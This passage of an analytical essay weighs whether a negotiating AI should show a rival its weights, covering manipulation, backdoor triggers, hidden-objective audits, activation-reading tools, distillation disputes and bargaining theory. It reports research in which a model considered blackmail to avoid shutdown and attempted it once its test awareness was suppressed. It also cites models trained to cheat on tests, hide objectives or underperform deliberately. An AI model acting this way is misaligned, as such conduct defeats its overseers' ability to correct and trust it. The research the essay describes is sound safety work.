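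*GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) retested this method and two similar ones alongside methods that needed less access, using 729 products and other items in lists of up to ten. The white-box attackers had the ranking model's weights but did not know the shopping platform's prompt. Their text raised an item by at most about 0.3 places on average in a list of ten. The best rewriting styles raised it by 0.7 to 1.1 places, even though the rewriting model had no access to the ranking model. The most effective method tested messages on the live system, with the platform's prompt in place, and kept those that worked.

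This is the closest available comparison of how useful weights and ordinary access are to a manipulator, and the methods that used the weights did worst overall, although one white-box method did well on one of the five collections of items. The weights might be more useful to a rival that used its copy to rehearse instead of to compute gradients. But it would still have to guess the prompt, and Nimase and colleagues' results suggest that a wrong guess would make rehearsal much less useful.

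If an AI showed the rival its prompt as well as its weights, to give fuller assurance, it would remove the main obstacle to rehearsal. It could reduce this risk by showing the prompt only inside a sealed inspection or, before negotiating, by changing the parts of the prompt that don't affect its promises.

### Hidden triggers and loyalties

A model can have a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when its input contains a particular trigger. A developer might install one deliberately, or an outsider might add one by tampering with the training data. A trained-in loyalty could work similarly, for example if an AI offered better terms whenever it believed it was dealing with a certain company. The AI might not know that it had either. By showing its weights, it could then give its rival a way to influence its choices that it had never had the chance to remove.

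Finding a trigger is hard with present methods. Graham and colleagues trained models to answer science questions wrongly when a secret phrase appeared, then searched for the phrase using the weights and the unwanted behavior. The better of two white-box methods recovered a one-token phrase (a token is a word or part of a word) in about 5 percent of attempts. Neither method recovered a phrase of two or three tokens. The search changes one token at a time, with no sign of progress until the whole phrase is in place.

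The team had much more success when it knew what to look for inside the model. One of its models gave wrong answers whenever a system log suggested that someone was auditing it. The team used examples of such logs to train a simple detector for the matching pattern in the model's activations, then searched for text that would trigger the detector. This text made the model answer wrongly nearly 100 percent of the time. A rival would not normally have such examples, but an inspector able to read an AI's goals from its weights might well find the pattern without them.

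The rival may not need the original trigger, because in some of Graham and colleagues' tests, the search found other text that produced the hidden behavior. These experiments did not cover loyalties, which may be harder to find because a preference for one party can look like an honest judgement about that party.

### Would a capable AI notice?

One objection is that a capable AI would recognise manipulation and ignore it. The market experiment partly supports this, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every tactic. Smith and colleagues found that AIs are good at recognising threats. In separate tests, one agent had to approve or reject another's requests. When it rejected a request after a threat, it named the threat 80 percent of the time and usually added that the threat had not affected its decision.

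The same agents were much worse at recognising lies. Telling the other agent to use deception raised approvals by 31 percentage points, while telling it to use threats raised them by only 6. A threat is visible in the message, but a false claim can look like any other statement, and the target often can't check it. A rival with a copy could learn which false claims the AI accepts.

Manipulation can also be entirely truthful. Some rewriting instructions in *E-GEO* (2025), a set of tests for online shopping, change only how the text presents a product's facts. Nimase and colleagues found that a language model acting as a judge could, on average, distinguish every effective kind of manipulated text from ordinary descriptions. But when they set the judge to flag only 6 percent of the ordinary descriptions, the search on the live system and several strong rewrites kept most of their advantage.

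A rival with a copy can also practise evading this recognition. It can discard every message that makes the copy suspicious and keep those that work unnoticed. It could also watch the copy's activations for signs of suspicion that don't appear in its replies. Nobody in these experiments tried this against a negotiating AI. The nearest evidence comes from work by Nasr and colleagues on planted instructions, where defences that had looked strong mostly failed once attackers adapted to them.

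The AI's best protection may be a rule that works even when the AI fails to spot manipulation. It could set its limits before the talks begin and refuse to act on any claim it cannot verify. If the AI applied this rule consistently, a rival that found it in the weights could not persuade the AI to make an exception. But the AI would also have to ignore true claims it could not check, so it would lose some good deals.

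## Can the rival learn its plans and the worst terms it would accept?

Suppose an AI is selling a machine for its owner. It would accept any price from 40 upwards, and the buyer would pay up to 100. These limits are their reservation values. A price of 70 would split the total gain of 60 evenly, giving each side 30. If exposure reveals the AI's minimum to the buyer, and the buyer can make a final offer, it offers 41. The AI still does better by accepting than by walking away, but it gains 1 instead of 30, and the 29 it loses goes to the buyer.

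The AI loses less from exposure if the buyer already had the stronger position. Suppose a buyer can make a final offer but knows only that the AI's limit is between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. The AI accepts an offer of *p* with probability *p*/100, and the buyer then earns 100 − *p*, so the buyer's best offer is 50. Without exposure, the AI would have gained 10 from this buyer, and with exposure it loses 9 of that.

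Secrecy can also prevent a sale that would benefit both sides. If the AI's limit were 60, it would refuse the offer of 50, whereas a buyer that had read the limit would offer 61. Disclosure then solves the problem of private information that Fearon described, but the buyer gets nearly all the benefit. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) describes the usual starting point for language-model negotiators, in which neither side knows whether an acceptable price exists and each has to infer this from the other's messages and offers.

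### Searching for the limit on a copy

A rival with a copy of the AI could ask it for its lowest price, but the copy might lie. It is safer to test the copy with offers and see which ones it accepts. Suppose the AI's limit is 40, and it accepts every offer at or above its limit and refuses every offer below it. If prices run from 0.1 to 100 in steps of 0.1, there are 1,000 possible limits. The rival offers 50 and the copy accepts. The rival restarts the copy and offers 25, which it refuses, then 37.5, which it also refuses, then 43.8, which it accepts. The limit must now lie between 37.6 and 43.8. Each answer halves the number of possibilities, and ten halvings can separate 1,024 values, so ten answers are enough to find the limit.

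A real model's answers vary, so the rival can make each offer 50 times and look for the price at which the model starts to accept more often than it refuses. That takes about 500 runs.

Nobody can search this way in a live negotiation, because if the AI accepts an offer of 50, the buyer has bought the machine at that price. The buyer has to start low and raise the offer gradually, and the AI sees every offer and can raise its demands or leave.

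The search also needs a copy with the same limit as the original. If the 40 is in the AI's prompt, or the plan for this sale is in its notes, a copy of the weights lacks that information and would bargain from whatever habits it learned in training. The search works directly when the AI sets its own limit from facts the rival can also give the copy, such as the machine's age and the going price.

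Even without the prompt, a copy would help the rival interpret the live AI's behavior. The rival could run the copy with prompts that set different limits and record its opening offers and how fast it concedes. Suppose the copy opens at 80 in 30 percent of runs when its limit is 40, but in only 10 percent when its limit is 60. If the live AI opens at 80, the odds that its limit is 40 rather than 60 triple. Later offers would narrow the range further, provided the rival has guessed the rest of the prompt well enough.

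### Limits that leak through ordinary bargaining

A rival that has never seen an AI's weights can still learn a lot from how it bargains. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) gives an example in which Alice's agent is buying health insurance with a secret budget of $3,000. The agent offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. Encryption can hide the budget, but the shrinking increases suggest that it is close to $3,000.

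Rani generated 3,000 artificial negotiations and trained three kinds of prediction program to infer the secret limit from the offers. A guess counted as correct if it missed the limit by no more than 5 percent of the full range. The programs were right 82 to 83 percent of the time, compared with about 10 percent for always guessing the middle of the range. However, the negotiators were simple scripts whose offers rose along a smooth curve that reached the limit in the last possible round, so the pattern was easier to find than it would be in a language model's offers.

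When Rani added random noise to the offers, mostly in the early rounds, accuracy fell to between 33 and 40 percent. The noise also reduced the share of negotiations that ended in agreement from 97 to 90 percent and made the average negotiation take 1.43 times as long. The prediction programs in this test were trained on offers without noise. A rival with a copy of the AI could generate thousands of noisy negotiations and train its own prediction programs on them, so the noise would probably protect an exposed AI less.

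Language models also reveal secrets in what they write. *MAGPIE* (2025), a set of privacy tests for AI agents, had some negotiators judge for themselves what was sensitive and explicitly ordered others to keep certain facts secret, with penalties for disclosure. The orders reduced the leakage rate by only 4.1 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An AI that already reveals secrets when it negotiates has less to lose by showing its weights.

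### Can the rival use what it learns?

Theory predicts that a bargainer who knows the other side's limit will take most of the surplus. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) found that language models without special training do the opposite. It tested five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, with two instances of the same model haggling over cheap groceries such as rice and tinned tuna. In each of up to six rounds, both named a price and sent a message. Once the buyer's bid reached the seller's asking price, they traded at the midpoint of the two prices.

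The buyer got 32 to 37 percent of the surplus when only it knew both limits, and the seller got 28 to 42 percent when only it knew both. The side that knew less opened with a high demand, and the side that knew more conceded towards it. The better-informed models tried to mislead their opponents but gained nothing by it.

Training removed this weakness. Miceli-Barone and colleagues took a small open model, Qwen3-8B, and rewarded it for buying at low prices from an untrained seller whose limit it knew. The average price moved in the buyer's favor by about 45 percent of the surplus, which would be 27 of the 60 in the machine example. When neither side knew the other's limit, the same trained buyers moved the price by only 12 to 21 percent of the surplus. Some of the difference may be because the buyer that knew the limit had more room to improve, if the untrained Qwen model wasted that knowledge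 as the other five models did. When the team trained a seller instead, one training method pushed the average price above the most the buyer should have paid, so the buyer lost money on average. An AI that opens its weights therefore shouldn't count on its rival bargaining badly.

Those experiments mostly gave one side an advantage, whereas in mutual disclosure each side may learn the other's limit. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested mutual disclosure with ten models, again using separate instances of the same model as buyer and seller. It scored each result from 0 to 1, where 1 is an even split and 0 is no deal. A sale at 41 in the machine example would score 0.07. In one condition, both sides were told only whether a profitable price existed. In the other, they were told both exact limits. In negotiations of up to six messages, GPT-6 Sol's average score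 rose from 0.71 to 0.83 when both sides knew the exact limits. Grok 4.7's fell from 0.71 to 0.17, and GPT-5.1's fell from 0.77 to 0.57.

So an AI's loss from showing its limit depends on who reads it. GPT-6 Sol seems to have used the numbers to find a fair price, while with Grok 4.7 they led to lopsided deals or none. The same team also had agents swap two kinds of goods. When GPT-6 Sol agents knew the other side's exact valuations, rather than only which good it preferred, their combined gains fell from 98 to 91 percent of the maximum. They made more counteroffers that increased their own share but reduced the total. With the same information, Claude Sonnet 5's combined gains rose from 72 to 86 percent, so knowing exact valuations can also help two agents find a better trade.

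### Reading hidden goals and plans

A rival might care less about the AI's price than about whether the AI has another buyer waiting or intends to break the agreement later. Researchers study how well an inspector could find such things by training a model to keep a secret and then trying to extract it. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score models during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. They tested whether teams with black-box or white-box access could discover this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams did. It also cites a study by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

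Other experiments found less benefit from having the weights. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide a secret word, a coded instruction they were following from the prompt, or the user's gender. All the models denied this knowledge when asked directly. A second, smaller model then tried to guess each secret using different techniques. The best technique was to write the opening of the secret-keeping model's reply, such as an admission that it had a secret, and let it finish the sentence. This and a similar method succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on the coded instruction and the user's gender. Reading the activations helped less. For the secret word, no method worked well under direct questioning.

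Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without its secret appearing in its activations. When the models used their secrets in ordinary conversation, reading the activations helped the guesser in most cases. So an inspector looking for a plan would do better to put the copy in a situation where it uses the plan than to ask about the plan directly.

The winning methods count as black-box because they use only text, but they still require unusual control over the model. Someone with a copy can write the negotiator's half of the conversation, which a customer talking to a live negotiator cannot do. The result shows that the holder of a copy may not need to understand the weights to extract secrets from it, so it is no reason to think that handing over a copy is safe. However, the coded instruction was in the prompt that the researchers gave the model, so a rival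 whose copy lacked that prompt could not have extracted the instruction by any of these methods.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a larger comparison with 56 models, each trained to hide one of 14 behaviors, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. When the investigator could only chat with the model, one of the guesses was right in 35.5 percent of runs. This rose to 58 percent with the best tool, which had the model continue many different pieces of raw text outside the chat format.

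The white-box tools improved the investigator's results on some models and worsened them on others. On models that had learned their behavior from written descriptions and had milder secrecy training, the tools raised the average success rate from 40 to 47 percent. On models with stronger secrecy training, the investigator did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse with the tools than with chat alone. It often had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. In one case the internal evidence pointed to programming-test formats, but the investigator did not realize that the model was cheating by writing the expected test answers into its code. A more capable inspector might well have realized this.

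Methods for reading activations are improving quickly. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a second language model to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them in plain English. In one example, the model being read had to lead a user to the word "tree" without saying it, and the second model identified both the goal and the word. But *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) warns that fine-tuning can leave such readers unable to detect particular concepts.

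*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) gives the clearest look so far at strategy that a model leaves unspoken. Its tool, the Jacobian lens, lists words that a model's activations make it more likely to say, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to have a hidden objective. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the list even when the user asked for 17 times 23, but never for a version of the model without that objective. The researchers already knew which words to look for, and a rival usually would not.

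Gurnee and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a fictional job with access to a company's emails. The model read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Before it wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage", "threatening" and "survival". But the unaltered model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. The activations revealed an option the model had considered, and a rival would have been wrong to conclude that the model had decided on it.

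Another of their experiments comes closer to finding a negotiator's limit. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, then forced its reply to begin with the option it liked less. In 88 percent of cases the model went on to argue for that option, yet the word "BUT" was far more prominent in its activations than when the forced choice was one it liked. A rival could similarly make a copy accept a series of offers and look for the price at which the objection fades. Nobody has reported testing this with prices.

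The lens finds only concepts that are active in the model at that moment and correspond to a single word or word fragment. Gurnee and colleagues caution that it might not detect a well-practised behavior.

### Would the copy notice the test?

The copy might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. It could refuse anything below 90 in a test, even though the original would accept 45 from a real buyer. The rival's search would then return the wrong limit.

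In the email experiment, Sonnet 4.5 called the situation a test in its reasoning in 71 percent of runs, and words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens early in the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues then removed the directions for a list of such words from the activations. After this change, the model mentioned a test in only 3 percent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7 percent), up from none. It still refused in most of the altered runs, usually because it judged blackmail to be wrong.

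The experiment shows that test awareness can hide a behavior, and that somebody with white-box access can detect this awareness and largely suppress it. A rival could therefore use this method on a copy that changes its behavior because it suspects a test. But removing ideas such as "simulation" and "experiment" might change other parts of the model's reasoning, and the rival could not check the result against the original without starting to negotiate.

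Copies that cannot tell a rehearsal from a real sale protect the AI in a different way. If the AI expects rivals to search its copies, then its answer in a rehearsal helps set the real offer. It therefore has reason to refuse 41 every time, because its refusal may be the one that persuades the rival to offer more. The rival would then find a higher limit, which would be the AI's true limit.

### When a visible limit helps

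An AI's limit can also change after it has shown its weights. Its owner might replace the 40 in the prompt with 65, or another buyer might offer 65, and a rival that inspected only the weights would not know. But if the AI really will refuse offers below 65, it loses every sale to buyers who would have paid between 40 and 65.

That sacrifice can help if the other side sees it. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. Saying that he won't go higher is useless, because the seller will assume he is bluffing. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to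 him. He shows the seller the bet, and the seller can then either accept $16,000 or keep the house.

White-box access could make an AI's commitment credible, as the bet does. Suppose the AI selling the machine has a fixed disposition to refuse anything below 90. The buyer has no reason to take the AI's word for this, but a buyer who confirms it in the weights, and would pay up to 100, does best to offer 90. The AI then gains 50, compared with 30 from an even split and 1 if the buyer had found it willing to take 41. Schelling adds that a commitment is a needless loss of flexibility unless the other party can see and understand it. An AI therefore has a reason to open its weights if it is committed and to keep them closed if it is flexible.

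Current language models look flexible. In the grocery experiments, the five untrained models reached a deal in at least 97.5 percent of negotiations under every condition. Agreeing was sensible because every deal could benefit both sides, but such a high rate of agreement is little evidence that the models have a firm limit.

A disposition in the weights may also bind the AI less than it appears to. Schelling notes that the seller of the house could pay the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. A rival facing a stubborn AI could likewise go to its owner, who can rewrite the prompt, retrain the AI or sell the machine personally. The refusal holds only if the owner is unable or unwilling to step in. In Schelling's example of an agent with credible instructions, a buyer's board has authorised at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. The rival can also test messages on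 its copy beforehand, looking for one that makes the AI abandon its supposedly fixed limit.

The rival can make commitments too. If the buyer has verifiably committed to pay no more than 50, and the AI to accept no less than 90, they won't trade, although any price from 40 to 100 would have suited them both. Schelling illustrates the danger with two people bargaining by letter, where each might sign a binding offer before the other's arrives. Whoever commits first, and tells the other in time, gets the better terms. If two AIs show their weights at the same moment, each learns of the other's commitment only after making its own.

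Erdogan and colleagues saw something similar in auctions where three buyers and three sellers each named one price, with no chance to revise it. Participants who knew everyone's exact limits demanded more than those who knew only how the limits ranked. Many buyers then bid less than the sellers asked, and trades that would have benefited both fell through. For Claude Opus 5.5, the combined gains fell from 95 to 64 percent of the maximum, and for Grok 4.7 from 97 to 62 percent.

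Parties that can keep talking may avoid deadlock. Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* builds on Schelling's idea with a formal model in which backing down from a demand carries a penalty and each side's demand determines how firmly it can commit. In the model, bargainers who are familiar with each other agree at once, while other outcomes involve delay and gradual shifts in demands. Two AIs that had read each other's weights might qualify as familiar, but only if each could still make some concessions after seeing how firmly the other was committed.

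## What does the rival gain from a working copy?

A rival that loads a copy of an AI's weights onto suitable hardware can use it for anything the original can do, including jobs that have nothing to do with the agreement. By contrast, a rival that learns the AI's lowest price can use it in one negotiation, and a rival that learns how the developer trained the AI still has to do the training. After the weights are copied, the owner still has the original, so it loses only the advantage of having an AI that others lack. A sealed inspection would avoid this loss if the rival left without a copy.

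### What the rival can skip and what it still needs

The rival's largest saving is the computing power needed for training. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates in its essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations to train. R1 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token it writes, and a network needs roughly two operations per weight, so each token takes about 74 billion operations. The computing power used to train R1 could therefore produce about 54 trillion tokens, enough for half a billion books of 100,000 tokens each. A rival with a copy could skip the training and use all its computing power for useful work.

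The rival also skips the failed experiments. According to Epoch AI, AI companies use most of the computing power they buy for experiments rather than for the final training of the models they release. A company that knew exactly how a competitor had built its model would still need its own training run, which might take three months while the competitor moved ahead. In practice it would know less, and would also have to find out which methods worked. MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese developers that can learn from other companies' releases, still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

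However, the weights don't include the training data, the training software or the results of those experiments. The rival gets a finished model without learning how to build the next one, although a capable copy could help with that research.

To use the copy, the rival needs software to run it and tools for the model to use, such as a web browser or a place to test code. The rival also needs its own data, because the original's notes, passwords and customer records are stored separately from the weights. It needs chips too, but running a model is less demanding than training one. Lawfare reports that DeepSeek tried to train its V4 model on chips from China's Huawei, failed, and went back to chips from America's Nvidia. It then used Huawei chips to run the finished model. A rival with hardware too weak to train such an AI might still be able to run a copy.

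### Why a copy is better than distillation

Rivals can already acquire some of an AI's abilities without its weights. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers to many questions and trains its own model on them. The stronger model is called the teacher and the new one the student. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

A full copy of R1 would perform like R1, whereas a student model trained on another model's answers usually ends up weaker than the original. Epoch AI compares R1 with several students trained on R1's answers. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 percent, a student with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the scores were 71.5, 62.1 and 33.8 percent.

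Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a company get close to the best models' broad abilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. Student models may do well on popular tests but worse elsewhere. Learning to reason across many kinds of task typically also requires reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and the student's developer has to pay for that itself. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times, and similarly concluded that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

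The teacher's owner can also make distillation harder. Anthropic, which makes Claude, hides the model's full reasoning from users and shows them a summary, because the full text is more useful for training a student. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a laboratory that sent over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract the reasoning. A few worked, and the laboratory used those in a larger campaign. Anthropic later said early evidence suggested that new safeguards had cut the data distillers collected by 90 to 99 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

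None of these defences works against a rival that has the weights. It can read all of the copy's reasoning and see the probability of every possible next token, and nobody can close its account. It could also distill the copy into a smaller model that costs less to run.

Distillers do have one advantage in that they can switch to newer models, whereas a copy of the weights stays at the same version. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that when the company released a new model during MiniMax's campaign against Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

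### Accusations of distillation and theft in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, of distilling Claude without permission. It counted over 16 million exchanges, over 13 million of them from MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September it had detected further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. It attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. IBTimes UK reports that on 30 September OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot.

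The US government made similar accusations. In April, White House official Michael Kratsios said these campaigns let foreign developers release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China). The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. The agencies also argued that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost left out the cost of data acquired through distillation, and said the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns.

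None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. Moonshot had previously denied developing its models through distillation. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the United States, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. At talks in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters.

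The figures come from the accusers, who have not published the account records that outsiders would need to check them. The figures also count how many questions the laboratories asked, which does not show how much their models improved. A later report that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came from anonymous sources. But if the accusations are roughly right, the accused laboratories went to great trouble for something less useful than a copy of the weights.

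Distillation leaves the weights with their owner. Stealing the weights would be closer to disclosing them, but the year's most striking theft case involved other secrets. In October, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that, according to a court filing, he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. His lawyers did not respond when asked for comment. Five people familiar with OpenAI said that staff had raised concerns about its security since before late 2022. The company replied that its recent actions showed its security programme "doing its job".

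If poor security means a rival is likely to steal the weights anyway, the AI gives up less by handing them over.

### How much is the lead worth?

When a rival gets a copy of an AI, the owner loses the extra income it would have earned while the rival caught up. Suppose an AI earns its owner $10 million a month more than it would if a rival had an equally good one, and the rival would need four months to build one. Giving the rival a copy then costs the owner at most 4 × $10 million = $40 million. If the rival takes a month to get the copy working, the maximum falls to $30 million.

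The copy also goes out of date. If the owner keeps improving its AI at a steady pace, the copy falls another month behind each month, and after four months it is no better than what the rival would have built by then on its own. Over those four months, the owner's lead averages two months instead of four. If the extra income is proportional to the lead, even a copy that works immediately costs the owner only about $20 million.

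A rival with enough hardware can always use the best open-weight models, because their developers publish the weights. The lag between these models and the best closed ones therefore helps estimate how long the rival would take to catch up. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the strongest open models had trailed the strongest closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so four months may understate how long a rival would need.

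Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the institute's work on the subject, has no newer estimate of the general gap as of late November 2026. Its newer estimates for particular skills show longer gaps: about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, and six to seven months in computer security. In July, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months in computer security, down from six to ten months for earlier open models. DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model trailed the best models by three to six months.

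A lead can also shrink faster than its owner expects. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled leading American models on key benchmarks. Those benchmarks may not have tested the cyber capabilities he meant, so his estimate could still have been right.

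Open models may owe some of their progress to distillation, or training on the outputs of closed models. A rival that could not use those outputs might be further behind, and a copy would then save it more time. The four-month figure also compares released models, so it may understate the value of an AI that its developer has kept private.

A lead is worth much more if it could decide a contest permanently. Suppose a permanent win is worth $10 billion, and giving away the lead reduces the owner's chance of winning from 50 to 45 percent. The expected loss is 0.05 × $10 billion = $500 million, many times the lost monthly income in the earlier example.

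If AIs greatly speed up AI research, a company with a better AI could use it to build an even better successor, so a small lead would grow. Epoch AI thinks the speedup is still too small to change the competition but will probably become much larger within a few years. A rival with a copy could use it to speed up its own research, and would keep some of that progress after the copy was out of date.

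A few months could also matter in computer security. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open model from Zhipu, could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases at about $1,000 each. If only one side in a conflict had such an AI, that side could attack many systems before the other learned how to protect them.

These calculations cover a single rival. If it sold the file or published it, the owner would lose its lead over everyone else too.

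### Retraining the copy or passing it off as the original

The rival could train its copy to pursue the rival's own interests. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that people can modify open models for their own needs and remove the guardrails that stop the models from helping with dangerous tasks. Retraining the copy would cost far less than building a new model. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 into another model takes around 4 billion tokens of text, whereas developers train large models from scratch on trillions.

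An AI that shows a rival its weights to prove that it keeps promises may give the rival a version that no longer keeps them. If the AI has goals of its own, this could be worse than losing income, because its skills would serve goals it opposes.

The rival could use an unaltered copy to deceive an ally that knows the AI only through messages, because the copy writes in the same style, has the same general knowledge and would make similar decisions. The copy could ask the ally for information, or insult the ally to damage the relationship. Checking the copy's weights would not expose the fraud, because they would be identical to the original's. The ally would have to ask for something the weights do not contain, such as a message signed with the AI's secret cryptographic key or a detail from their private records.

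Some evidence suggests that users do not notice when one model replaces another. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic's models over ten days, mostly to Claude Opus, and presented the answers as coming from its own Kimi model. It accuses DeepSeek of doing the same with some requests. This evidence relies on Anthropic's account, and the deception ran the other way, with companies presenting a rival's model as their own. The customers also had no particular reason to check, whereas an ally discussing military plans would.

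### Why disclosure cannot be undone

A rival can keep a copy for years and study it again whenever better tools appear. When the AI decides whether to disclose its weights, it knows roughly what current tools can find in them, but future tools may find much more. A backdoor trigger that current searches usually miss might be easy to find in five years.

By then the copy will probably be useless for work. But later versions of the AI may have inherited its dispositions, just as several other Go programs shared KataGo's weakness. The rival could study the old copy to learn how the new AI bargains, or to look for flaws that both have. The old weights may also contain traces of private data that remain sensitive long after the AI has retired.

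The AI cannot undo the disclosure by ending the agreement. The rival can promise to delete the file, but the AI has no way to confirm that it deleted every copy. A company that discovers a distillation campaign can block the accounts and protect what the distillers have not yet taken. With full disclosure, the rival has everything from the first day, even if it breaks the agreement the next. An AI that wants to be able to withdraw therefore has to avoid handing over a full copy.

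### When a copy costs little

If both AIs are equally capable, neither gains much by running the other. The exchange can still be unequal if one side has more hardware. A side with ten times as much could run about ten times as many copies of any AI it received. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI.

If the weights are already public, the rival can download them and gains nothing from being shown them. But many businesses train public models further on their own data and may keep the resulting weights private. A rival that obtained those weights would gain only what the further training added, which might be little for a customer-service assistant and a lot for an AI trained on years of confidential negotiations.

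The owner also loses little if it is about to replace the model. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 13 November 2025 and the stronger GPT-5.2 on 11 December, so a copy of GPT-5.1 would have trailed OpenAI's best model within a month. An owner could wait to disclose a model until its successor was ready. But the rival would then inspect a model about to leave service, and its findings might not apply to the new one.

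Finally, a rival without enough hardware can't make much use of a copy, but this protects the owner only while the shortage lasts. Epoch AI notes that Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad or smuggle chips, and a rival that kept the file could start running it once it had enough of either. Studying a copy for weaknesses also takes far less hardware than running thousands of copies as workers, so a shortage offers little protection against it.

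## When does exposure cost more than the deal is worth?

An AI gains from showing its weights to a rival only if its share of the agreement is worth more than what the rival can take from it afterwards. This depends on how the two sides divide the benefits of agreeing and how much the rival learns beyond what it came to check. Researchers have studied both questions for states deciding whether to admit foreign inspectors.

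### A strong country with a weak point

DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt an example from the political scientists Slantchev and Tarar (2011). Two countries are on the verge of war over territory. Country 1 offers a split, and if country 2 rejects it, they fight. Country 2's army is either weak or strong, and only country 2 knows which. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it makes an offer that only a weak country would accept. If country 2's army is strong after all, it rejects the offer and they go to war.

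Country 2 could prevent this by letting inspectors assess its army. But it also has a weak point, which is equally likely to be in either of two places. Country 1 can launch a sneak attack on one of them, whether or not there is a war. It would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one, so it won't guess. Inspectors who measure the army's strength would also find out where the weak point is.

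In models of this kind, strong parties often reveal their strength. Opponents then take silence as a sign of weakness, which pushes the next strongest to reveal theirs, and so on. Game theorists call this unraveling. Unraveling fails here because a strong country 2 cannot prove its strength without showing country 1 its weak point, which would leave it worse off. So it stays silent, country 1 cannot tell it from a weak country, and they fight a war that disclosure could have prevented.

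### The same example with two AIs

The numbers in this version are illustrative. Two AIs dispute a prize worth 1, and fighting reduces each one's payoff by 0.1. AI 2 wins a fight with probability 0.6 if it is strong and 0.2 if it is weak. Fighting is therefore worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to a strong AI 2 and 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to a weak one. AI 1 thinks there is a 30 percent chance that AI 2 is strong and makes one final offer.

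AI 1 can play safe by offering 0.5, which either type accepts, or it can offer 0.1, which only the weak type accepts.

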